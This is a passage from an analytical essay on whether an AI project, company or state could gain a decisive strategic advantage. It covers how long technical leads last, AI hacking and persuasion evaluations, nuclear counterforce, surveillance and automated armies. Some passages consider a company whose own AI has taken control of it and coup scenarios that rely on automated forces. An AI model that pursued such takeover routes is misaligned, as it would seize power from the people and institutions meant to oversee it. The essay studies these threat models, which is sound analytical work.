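A sudden rise on a test like ARC-AGI-3 is about equally likely on both routes. So is the faster growth since 2024, because a new method, better tools or more money could each have caused it. Even the discovery of another method as important as the transformer wouldn't be enough to tell the two routes apart, since AI tools might have found it. We would also need to know whether its owner got ahead through the method alone or through tools that kept finding further improvements.

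## Whether a leader can keep its advantage long enough to use it

A project that gets ahead, whether through one discovery or through better tools, needs time to turn its lead into power. Its lead can be measured in ideas or in time. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has that its rivals lack. A time lead is how long the rivals would need to have as many discoveries as the leader has now. When research speeds up, one can grow while the other shrinks, and Kokotajlo's first argument about this was wrong because he confused the two.

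### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the others even if the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Christiano made that comparison, and many people conclude from it that no project could gain such a lead. Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but put the chance at 30% or more that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world, whether or not it used that ability.

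He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in the world of 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* gives the Gulf War as a modern example of a 20–30 year lead. An American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

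If progress becomes ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 did before, and at 100 times as fast, 0.3 years are enough. Kokotajlo thought that leads of this length were fairly common in technology, so a decisive advantage might not require an unusually large lead.

The historical claim is more convincing about battles than about conquest. An army from 1939 fighting in 1910 would have needed fuel, steel and spare parts that the industry of 1910 might not have been able to supply. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban and still failed to keep control of Afghanistan.

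Kokotajlo also answered the objection that a leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 30 private ones, and each rival has 20. The leader can then use 1,030 ideas and each rival 1,020, so the leader is ahead of each of them even though it discovered only a small share of the ideas it uses.

In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing and live on investment or government money, while the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equated six months at that point with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

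### When everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later rejected the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.) He had assumed that a project three years ahead at the start of the takeoff could quite easily stay three years ahead, but time leads shrink automatically when rivals speed up.

Suppose the leader has 30 private ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If the rival's pace then rises to 100 ideas a year while the leader's private ideas grow to 60, the leader has twice as many private ideas as before but is only 0.6 years ahead.

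At the old pace of ten ideas a year, a 30-year lead was 300 ideas. At the new pace, 300 ideas take three years, so a three-year lead would be as large as the old 30-year one. But the leader has only 60 private ideas. To stay three years ahead, it would have had to grow its stock of private ideas from 30 to 300, which Kokotajlo says is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

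The time lead would stay the same if every project kept all its ideas secret. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong tailwind that pushes both cars equally and so shortens the time between them.

We can put this into a formula. If the leader gains private ideas at a steady rate, its private stock equals that rate multiplied by how long an idea stays private on average. Dividing by the rival's pace gives

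time lead = (leader's private ideas per year / rival's ideas per year) × average time an idea stays private.

The leader's time lead depends on how much of the progress it makes by itself and how long its secrets last, not on the general pace of research. If its private ideas equal 10% of what the rival gains each year, and each stays private for three years, the lead is only 0.3 years. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead for a decisive advantage. If that company's secrets lasted a year, its lead would also be about 0.3 years, the bottom of his range.

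A commenter suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the idea lead rather than the time lead, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could be a better model. A leader with 300 private ideas might then be strong enough to dominate even if it were only a few months ahead, but it would still have to act within those months. Building factories, training soldiers and winning over officials may not speed up as much as research does, so a time lead can be too short to use even when the idea lead is very large.

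Counting ideas also leaves out which ideas each project has. A rival may have as many as the leader and still lack the one that matters, such as a way to find flaws in a particular kind of software. The lead that matters to the owner of a narrow system is therefore how long it alone has that capability. Another commenter called an overwhelming advantage in one capability "tall" and an advantage across many "broad". This commenter expected rapid progress whenever someone first pursues a capability successfully, because the easy discoveries come first. That could put the owner of a narrow system ahead suddenly, though the next project would also find those discoveries easy to make.

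### Private tools and tools for sale

A research tool that its developer sells to everyone speeds up both the developer and its rivals. If it makes the rival in our example 1.5 times as fast, the rival gains 15 ideas a year instead of ten, and a lead of 30 ideas shrinks from three years to two. To remain three years ahead, the developer has to use the tool to add 15 private ideas to its lead.

If the developer keeps the tool private, only its own research gets faster. In two years it does three years' worth of work at the old pace, which adds one year of work to its lead. If the rival then gets an equally good tool, it could do that extra year's work in eight months.

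In the earlier example, where faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, the extra lead from such a tool levels off at about seven months.

Real gains are probably smaller. By the rough calculation given earlier, coding tools may now make a laboratory's overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Two years of exclusive use would then put a laboratory about seven months ahead, but several companies already sell good coding tools, so nobody has had exclusive use for nearly that long. A company that used a new tool for two months before selling it would gain about 18 days. It could do this again with its next tool, but its competitors could do the same with theirs.

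### The costs of secrecy

A company that keeps its best tool private gives up the revenue from selling it. In 2019, Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. He took this as evidence that a parent company or investors would fund several years of secrecy. Such secrecy becomes harder to fund as research needs more chips.

Suppose a private tool makes research 1.3 times as fast, but the revenue lost by not selling it leaves the company with 20% fewer chips. If labour and chips have equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden assume, research becomes only 1.16 times as fast (1.3 × 0.8^0.5). Losing 41% of its chips would cancel the benefit. A company can avoid some of this loss by selling what the tool produces, such as models it helped to train, or software repairs that don't give customers the program that found the flaws. A government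 can pay for secrecy out of taxes.

Leaks can also erode a leader's advantage. Kokotajlo doesn't expect them to become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own bomb. England had less success keeping its early industrial technology at home, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out designs and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks secrets leak more from an entire economy than from a single AI project.

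If leaks don't speed up, faster research makes leaks less damaging. Suppose spies copy everything the leader has once every two years. A leader that gains ten private ideas a year never has more than 20, but one that gains 100 a year can have 200 just before the next theft. A commenter on the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* made a similar argument. Kokotajlo replied that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than it was in the past, though he didn't know whether the effect was strong enough to offset the automatic shrinking of time leads.

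Independent rediscovery, unlike theft, speeds up as research does. Rivals read the same public papers, and if they also have better tools, they will reach the leader's ideas sooner. If research becomes ten times faster and rediscovery takes a tenth as long, the leader's private stock of ideas doesn't grow and its lead in time shrinks to a tenth. Whether a leader can keep its advantage therefore depends a good deal on whether rivals usually catch up by stealing its ideas or by rediscovering them.

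Rivals might also form a coalition. If nine of them each had 20 private ideas and none overlapped, they could pool 180 ideas against the leader's 30. Kokotajlo doubted that this would happen easily, because he thought AI progress came largely from rare, clever people talking face to face, which is harder to share than goods. He added that a successful coalition would count as another project, so it could gain a decisive advantage too. His reply is weaker if chips matter as much as ideas, because the countries and companies that make chips could unite to stop supplying the leader. A coalition would also have trouble keeping its secrets, because they could leak from any of its nine laboratories.

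### How long leads last now

Epoch AI has measured how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen more models had led by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but often OpenAI was replacing its own model. By the index's current scores, OpenAI had the best model for all but 23 days between mid-April 2025 and June 2026. We can measure how long its competitors were behind by taking a leading model's score and finding the first model from another company to reach it.

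| Leading model | Score and date | First rival to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0, 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.4, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.7, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.9, 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |

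GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, was still first in June, but it led Claude Fable 5 by only 0.3 points, or about a week of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The uncertainty in each score is much larger than that gap. OpenAI therefore held first place for a long time even though it was only slightly ahead. All four delays in the table are below 0.3 years, so none would be decisive by Kokotajlo's standard even if progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

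Leads over the rest of the world are longer. Open-weight models matter here because anyone can download and run them, and their developers can't take them back. The best open-weight model in the June data, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, scored 152.7, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

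The real gaps could be longer than these scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that the index overestimates some models because developers can optimise them for particular benchmarks. If companies that are behind do this more than the leader, they will seem to catch up before they have.

### Capabilities that only some people can use

The figures also cover only released models, and a company can have a better one that outsiders can't use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Partners in the company's Project Glasswing were using the model to find and fix flaws before the public had access to it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model's release. The timing suggests that AI found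 many of them, but it doesn't show how many Mythos Preview found.

For a while, one company and its chosen partners had access to a valuable capability that others lacked. They used it for defence, which used up part of their advantage because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once the software's owner has fixed it. An attacker would have kept the flaws secret, so outsiders would have seen no rise in disclosures.

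Restricting a model can give defenders time, but only until somebody releases a similar one without restrictions. If skill at finding flaws spreads as quickly as general capability, defenders might have about seven months before an open-weight model catches up. It could spread faster or slower, since an overall score is weak evidence about any one skill.

### Economic leads that widen by themselves

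A short lead could still be decisive if it made the next lead larger. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase to mean an early lead in AI that keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because Sytsma does not claim that the richer side could force the other to obey.

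His model has two economies and assumes that AI can fully replace human workers. It follows the gap in the quality of their AI and the gap in how widely they use it. Once the initial head start is over, and if there are enough chips, the gaps change each year by

quality gap: −a × (quality gap) + b × (use gap)

use gap: c × (quality gap) − d × (use gap).

The gaps close at rates a and d as the follower copies and catches up. Wider use improves the AI, for example by producing data, and b measures how much. Better AI also leads to wider use, and c measures how much. If a and d are positive, the lead grows only when bc is larger than ad. With a and d at 0.2 and b and c at 0.1, two equal gaps halve about every seven years. If b and c are 0.3 instead, they double about every seven years. The size of the initial lead doesn't affect whether the gaps eventually shrink or grow.

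If a is negative, better AI directly helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, and the gap always grows. This is another form of the research-tool route. Sytsma also describes a slower process that applies when chips are scarce. The leader spends its extra income on chips, uses more AI, learns from using it and earns still more.

Sytsma simulated thousands of random combinations of these numbers over 20 years. The two economies converged in about 20% of cases whether the head start lasted three months or 24, so a longer head start didn't make the gap more likely to widen. But when investment responded quickly, the leader became 100 times as rich in 62% of cases with a 24-month head start, compared with 46% with a three-month one.

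Sytsma chose wide ranges because nobody knows the true values, so the percentages are not forecasts. His range for how the quality gap affects its own growth made AI progress self-reinforcing in about 62% of the combinations, and these accounted for 96% of the cases that reached a 100-fold gap. The results therefore depend heavily on how likely we think self-reinforcing AI progress is. Among the cases that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

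Whether the follower can limit the lead also depends on what caused it. Sytsma tested a package of measures, including tight controls on advanced chips, that began when the leader was already five times as rich. A medium-strength version prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6% of cases with it.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. One of its arguments relies on growth that is faster than exponential. Under exponential growth, a country that stays one year ahead always has the same multiple of its rival's output. Under the hyperbolic growth described earlier, output is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve becomes infinite, so the same one-year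 lead gives the leader a growing multiple of its rival's output. If the leader has four years left and the follower five, the leader's output is 1.25 times as large. When they have one year and two years left, it is twice as large, and at three months and 15 months it is five times as large.

Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily. This is a large omission, because those countries could see the gap widening and might prefer to act before it became too wide.

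### States and companies

Christiano accepts that a major state could get ahead of the others in technology and eventually win a war easily. He thinks faster progress would tend to shorten the time this takes. But he doesn't expect smaller groups, such as companies, to do the same.

The difference in size is a good reason for caution in applying Kokotajlo's 30-year figure to a company. The figure comes from the most powerful states, which already had large economies, armies and territories. A company with a thousandth of the world's output would have to double its share about nine times to reach half. A government could also tax or nationalise the company long before then.

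Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism, with the help of its technology and perhaps "some skullduggery", rather than by war. The company would need an advantage only over the people who could stop it, rather than over the whole world, and it could use the state's army and taxes afterwards. He usually assumes that the company's own AI has already taken control of the company, so the argument applies less directly to human owners with a narrow tool. They would have to do more of the planning themselves and stop employees who knew about the plan from telling anyone.

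## Whether superiority in one field is enough for control

A company that wanted to take over a government, as Kokotajlo imagines, would have to use its technical lead to make people obey it. In the direct-control route, it would do this mainly through a single outstanding skill. The skills people mention most often are hacking, persuasion, finding an enemy's nuclear weapons, surveillance and controlling armed machines. Researchers have tested AI carefully on the first two, and it does very well. For the others, we have to rely more on argument and history.

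### Breaking into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for AI to attack. Fully taking over one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

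AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be luck. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

Both networks were easy targets because the models started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The success rates are therefore hard to apply to a real attack. An attacker needs only one success, as Sotala points out, but a real company might notice the first failure and block further attempts.

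AISI then spent five months building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time, so this result is much less likely to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

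Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's main limits: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and the network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

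AI does less well against real products, though it is improving quickly. The security company Irregular gave models goals to achieve against current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even an attacker who can reliably break into computer systems gains only information and machines, not people's obedience. In late 2026, attackers using AI targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Such an outage can seriously harm people who depend on benefits, but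 it doesn't make the department's staff obey the attacker.

An attacker who wanted to paralyse a state would also have to control many networks at once. If there were 20 networks and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of taking each, the chance of taking all 20 would be only about 12%. But if the networks all ran the same flawed software, finding one flaw might give access to all of them, and the overall chance could be close to 90%. Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios rely on such shared flaws in an already automated army.

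Defenders can use the same skill. They can search their own systems with full access and as often as they like, while an attacker has to work from outside and avoid detection. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes similar trials across the wider public sector, and cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily carry over to real systems.

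A restricted release helps only organisations that act on what they find. Haigh advises fixing weaknesses within hours rather than days, and taking old systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them. Many organisations can't do this easily, so they may not use their head start. The head start may also be short. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and it later measured smaller gaps. But that comparison came before the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which open-weight developers may take longer to match.

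### Changing people's minds

The best test of AI persuasion compares it with people who are unusually good at persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The persuasive AIs were general language models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to give plenty of information.

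The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
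|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at recognizing a persuader's false claims.

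In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, usually about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation four and a half months after the first one.

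Persuading people in these experiments is still far from gaining political power. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that much time. Suppose a campaign does hold such conversations with a tenth of all voters just before an election, and 5% of those voters switch from its opponent. Then 0.5% of all voters change sides, and the gap between the two candidates moves by one percentage point. These figures are invented, but they show how a persuasion system could decide a close election without bringing the winner close to control of the country. The opponent might have a similar system, and the winner would still face courts, a legislature and another election.

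A company that supplied AI to both sides might have more influence than either of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could decide which positions its models will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so the company would already have an audience and could raise the same subject repeatedly. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading. If they do, the results from a single conversation understate what the owner of a popular assistant could achieve.

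Someone planning a coup might instead need to persuade only a few generals or officials. We can learn little about this from the experiments, because the participants were talking to strangers by text and had little to lose. A general could go to prison if the coup failed, and would probably want to know who was asking before agreeing to join.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons limit what even a far stronger state can demand. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of the United States and Russia in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but there are limits to what the United States can force Russia to do, because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation over anything it cares about enough. The threat works as long as Russia has a second-strike capability,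 the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

A state could try to remove its rival's ability to retaliate by destroying all of the rival's weapons at once, cutting communications between the rival's leaders and forces, or building missile defences that stop a retaliatory strike. AI might help with each. The first would require finding every missile silo, mobile launcher and submarine.

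Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely works in seawater. They are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous.

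AI is better suited to finding missile launchers that move by road. The United States probably has more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and a program trained on pictures of known launchers could greatly reduce the area they have to search. Here too, the defender can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

If a rival has 200 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13%. Raising that to 99% would require a 99.995% chance for each launcher. A weakness shared by the launchers could improve these odds, as it could with computer networks, but a single trick that fooled the attacker's search program could also hide many launchers at once.

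Winter-Levy and Lalwani's most important argument is that the attacker can't fully test the attack in advance. It can practise tracking its own submarines and try its program on old photographs, but it can't rehearse against the real enemy with all of the enemy's countermeasures in use. Even 100 perfect rehearsals would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of failure under rehearsal conditions was below about 3%. The same applies to an attack on the enemy's communications, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider the more plausible way to prevent retaliation. A president would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on an AI system's prediction that there would be no retaliation.

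The best counterargument is that AI could improve faster than the defender can respond. Winter-Levy accepts that this would leave an arsenal vulnerable for dangerous periods, and that some of the progress might be invisible. A rival would probably notice large numbers of sensors being placed in an ocean, but it might never learn that somebody had become much better at interpreting data they already had.

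*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century, while the newest American submarines would still be entering service. In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued, without assuming any such acceleration, that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

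This is a good reason not to assume that submarines will always be safe. It is a less convincing argument that a narrow system could win, because Pruet and colleagues describe general AI that speeds up science as a whole. New knowledge about sensing also has to be turned into equipment at sea, and some of that knowledge would help submarines hide.

An attacker that only wanted to make threats might not need to be certain it could destroy its rival's weapons. A government that wasn't sure its weapons would survive might give in, particularly if its own existence wasn't at stake. But it might also spread its weapons out, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or let more officers authorise their use. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to push states towards riskier arrangements like these even if deterrence survives. That could make the world much more dangerous without giving anyone control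 of it.

### Surveillance and armed machines

Surveillance is mainly useful to someone who already governs. A face-recognition program can match a person in a crowd to a photograph, but its owner also needs cameras, photographs and people to make arrests. A government has all of these, while a company with only the program would have to get them from a government or assemble them itself, and it would struggle to build a national police force in secret.

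There is evidence that AI surveillance helps governments stay in power. In 2023, the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and two colleagues compared records of local unrest in China with government purchases of face-recognition AI. They found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. But one party had already ruled China for more than 60 years and had a large police force, so the study doesn't show that surveillance could have put that party in power.

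A government with a program that identifies plotters would still need police. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the government. The program correctly identifies 99% of the plotters and wrongly identifies only 0.1% of everyone else. It produces a list of about 51,000 people, of whom only 990, or about 2%, are plotters. The police have to investigate the people on the list to find out which ones are plotters. A ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people could arrest everyone on the list, but this takes even more police and may create new opponents.

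Armed machines would matter because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, soldiers can disobey. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they began with an army and one of the world's largest surveillance organisations. The coup still collapsed in three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machines that obeyed every order would have removed this obstacle.

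The plotters would have needed those machines beforehand. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that even an AI as intelligent as a person at every task would depend on factories, laboratories, test ranges and battlefield information. In the Second World War, the P-51 fighter became a great success only after pilots reported its poor performance at altitude and engineers gave it a new engine. An AI might suggest the engine in seconds, but somebody would still have to build it, fit it and test the aircraft in flight.

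Lavelle's argument is about national armies. A small group might need far fewer weapons to seize one capital than a state needs to win a war, but even cheap drones require operators, batteries, repairs and explosives. Only someone who already controls an army can easily get many of these without attracting attention.

In Pruet and colleagues' interviews, senior national security experts worried that AI could be used to watch whole populations and suppress dissent, and that it could make war seem risk-free to those who start it. The interviews didn't measure these effects, and the first two worries mostly concern governments already in power. There is much less evidence on whether autonomous weapons keep rulers in power, since no government yet relies on them instead of soldiers to control its own people.

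### Enigma and the American nuclear monopoly

The breaking of Enigma, Turchin's best example of a narrow machine's great strategic value, also shows that the Allies needed much more than codebreaking. In May 1941, British commanders knew from decoded messages that German troops were about to land on Crete by air. Germany still captured the island in less than two weeks because the defenders were short of aircraft, heavy weapons and working radios.

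The advantage was also fragile. In February 1942, the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers couldn't read most of the submarines' messages for about ten months. Even when they could read them, the Allies had to avoid revealing that they had broken the code. Before attacking a convoy, for example, they often sent an aircraft to fly near it, so that Germany would think the aircraft had found it. Codebreaking saved many ships and probably shortened the war, but it worked by helping large armies, navies and air forces that already existed.

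The American nuclear monopoly was a much larger advantage. From July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city in one attack. During those years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly may have made Soviet leaders more cautious, but it didn't let the United States decide what happened in Eastern Europe, let alone the rest of the world.

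One objection is that the United States never tried to take control. Winter-Levy says that its leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Their restraint doesn't show that a more ruthless government would have failed.

It might well have failed, though. The United States had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. Bombers would have had to carry them deep into the Soviet Union, a very large country that had just survived losing more than 20 million people. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe. American leaders could have had many more bombs built if they had made it a priority, but they had also sent most of their soldiers home.

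The reply matters for AI because the owners of a powerful system may be less restrained than American leaders were in the 1940s, especially if automated forces let them fight without the agreement of voters or officers.

### When one field could be enough

Whether a narrow system is enough for control depends as much on the target's defences as on the strength of the attack. A cyber system might paralyse a government that runs everything on the same old software, but only inconvenience one that can disconnect its networks and carry on by telephone. A persuasion system would have more effect where voters hear from only one side. An owner who can choose the target could succeed against a small or badly protected country long before being able to challenge a major power.

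The owner must also finish before others respond, which is easiest when everything happens in software. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical break-in took less than a day, while armies take months or years to change their equipment and training. But the owner's organisation may be just as slow. Winter-Levy notes that states rarely adopt new technology as quickly as it appears, and they would be especially careful with a plan that could start a nuclear war.

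Secrecy gives the owner more time but makes testing harder. Each rehearsal involves more people and may leave traces, but without rehearsals the owner has less reason to believe the plan will work. A better program for reading existing satellite images is much easier to hide than a new fleet of underwater sensors or a sudden order for 100,000 drones.

An owner without a state or army would have to acquire one. A company could disable a ministry's computers, but the police would still work for the government and would know where the company's offices and data centres were. A ruler or a group of officers would already have the people and weapons that the company lacked. In a country with the automated army that Davidson and colleagues describe, superiority in cyber operations might be all they still needed. To control other nuclear powers as well, they would still have to risk a first strike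 that nobody could test beforehand.
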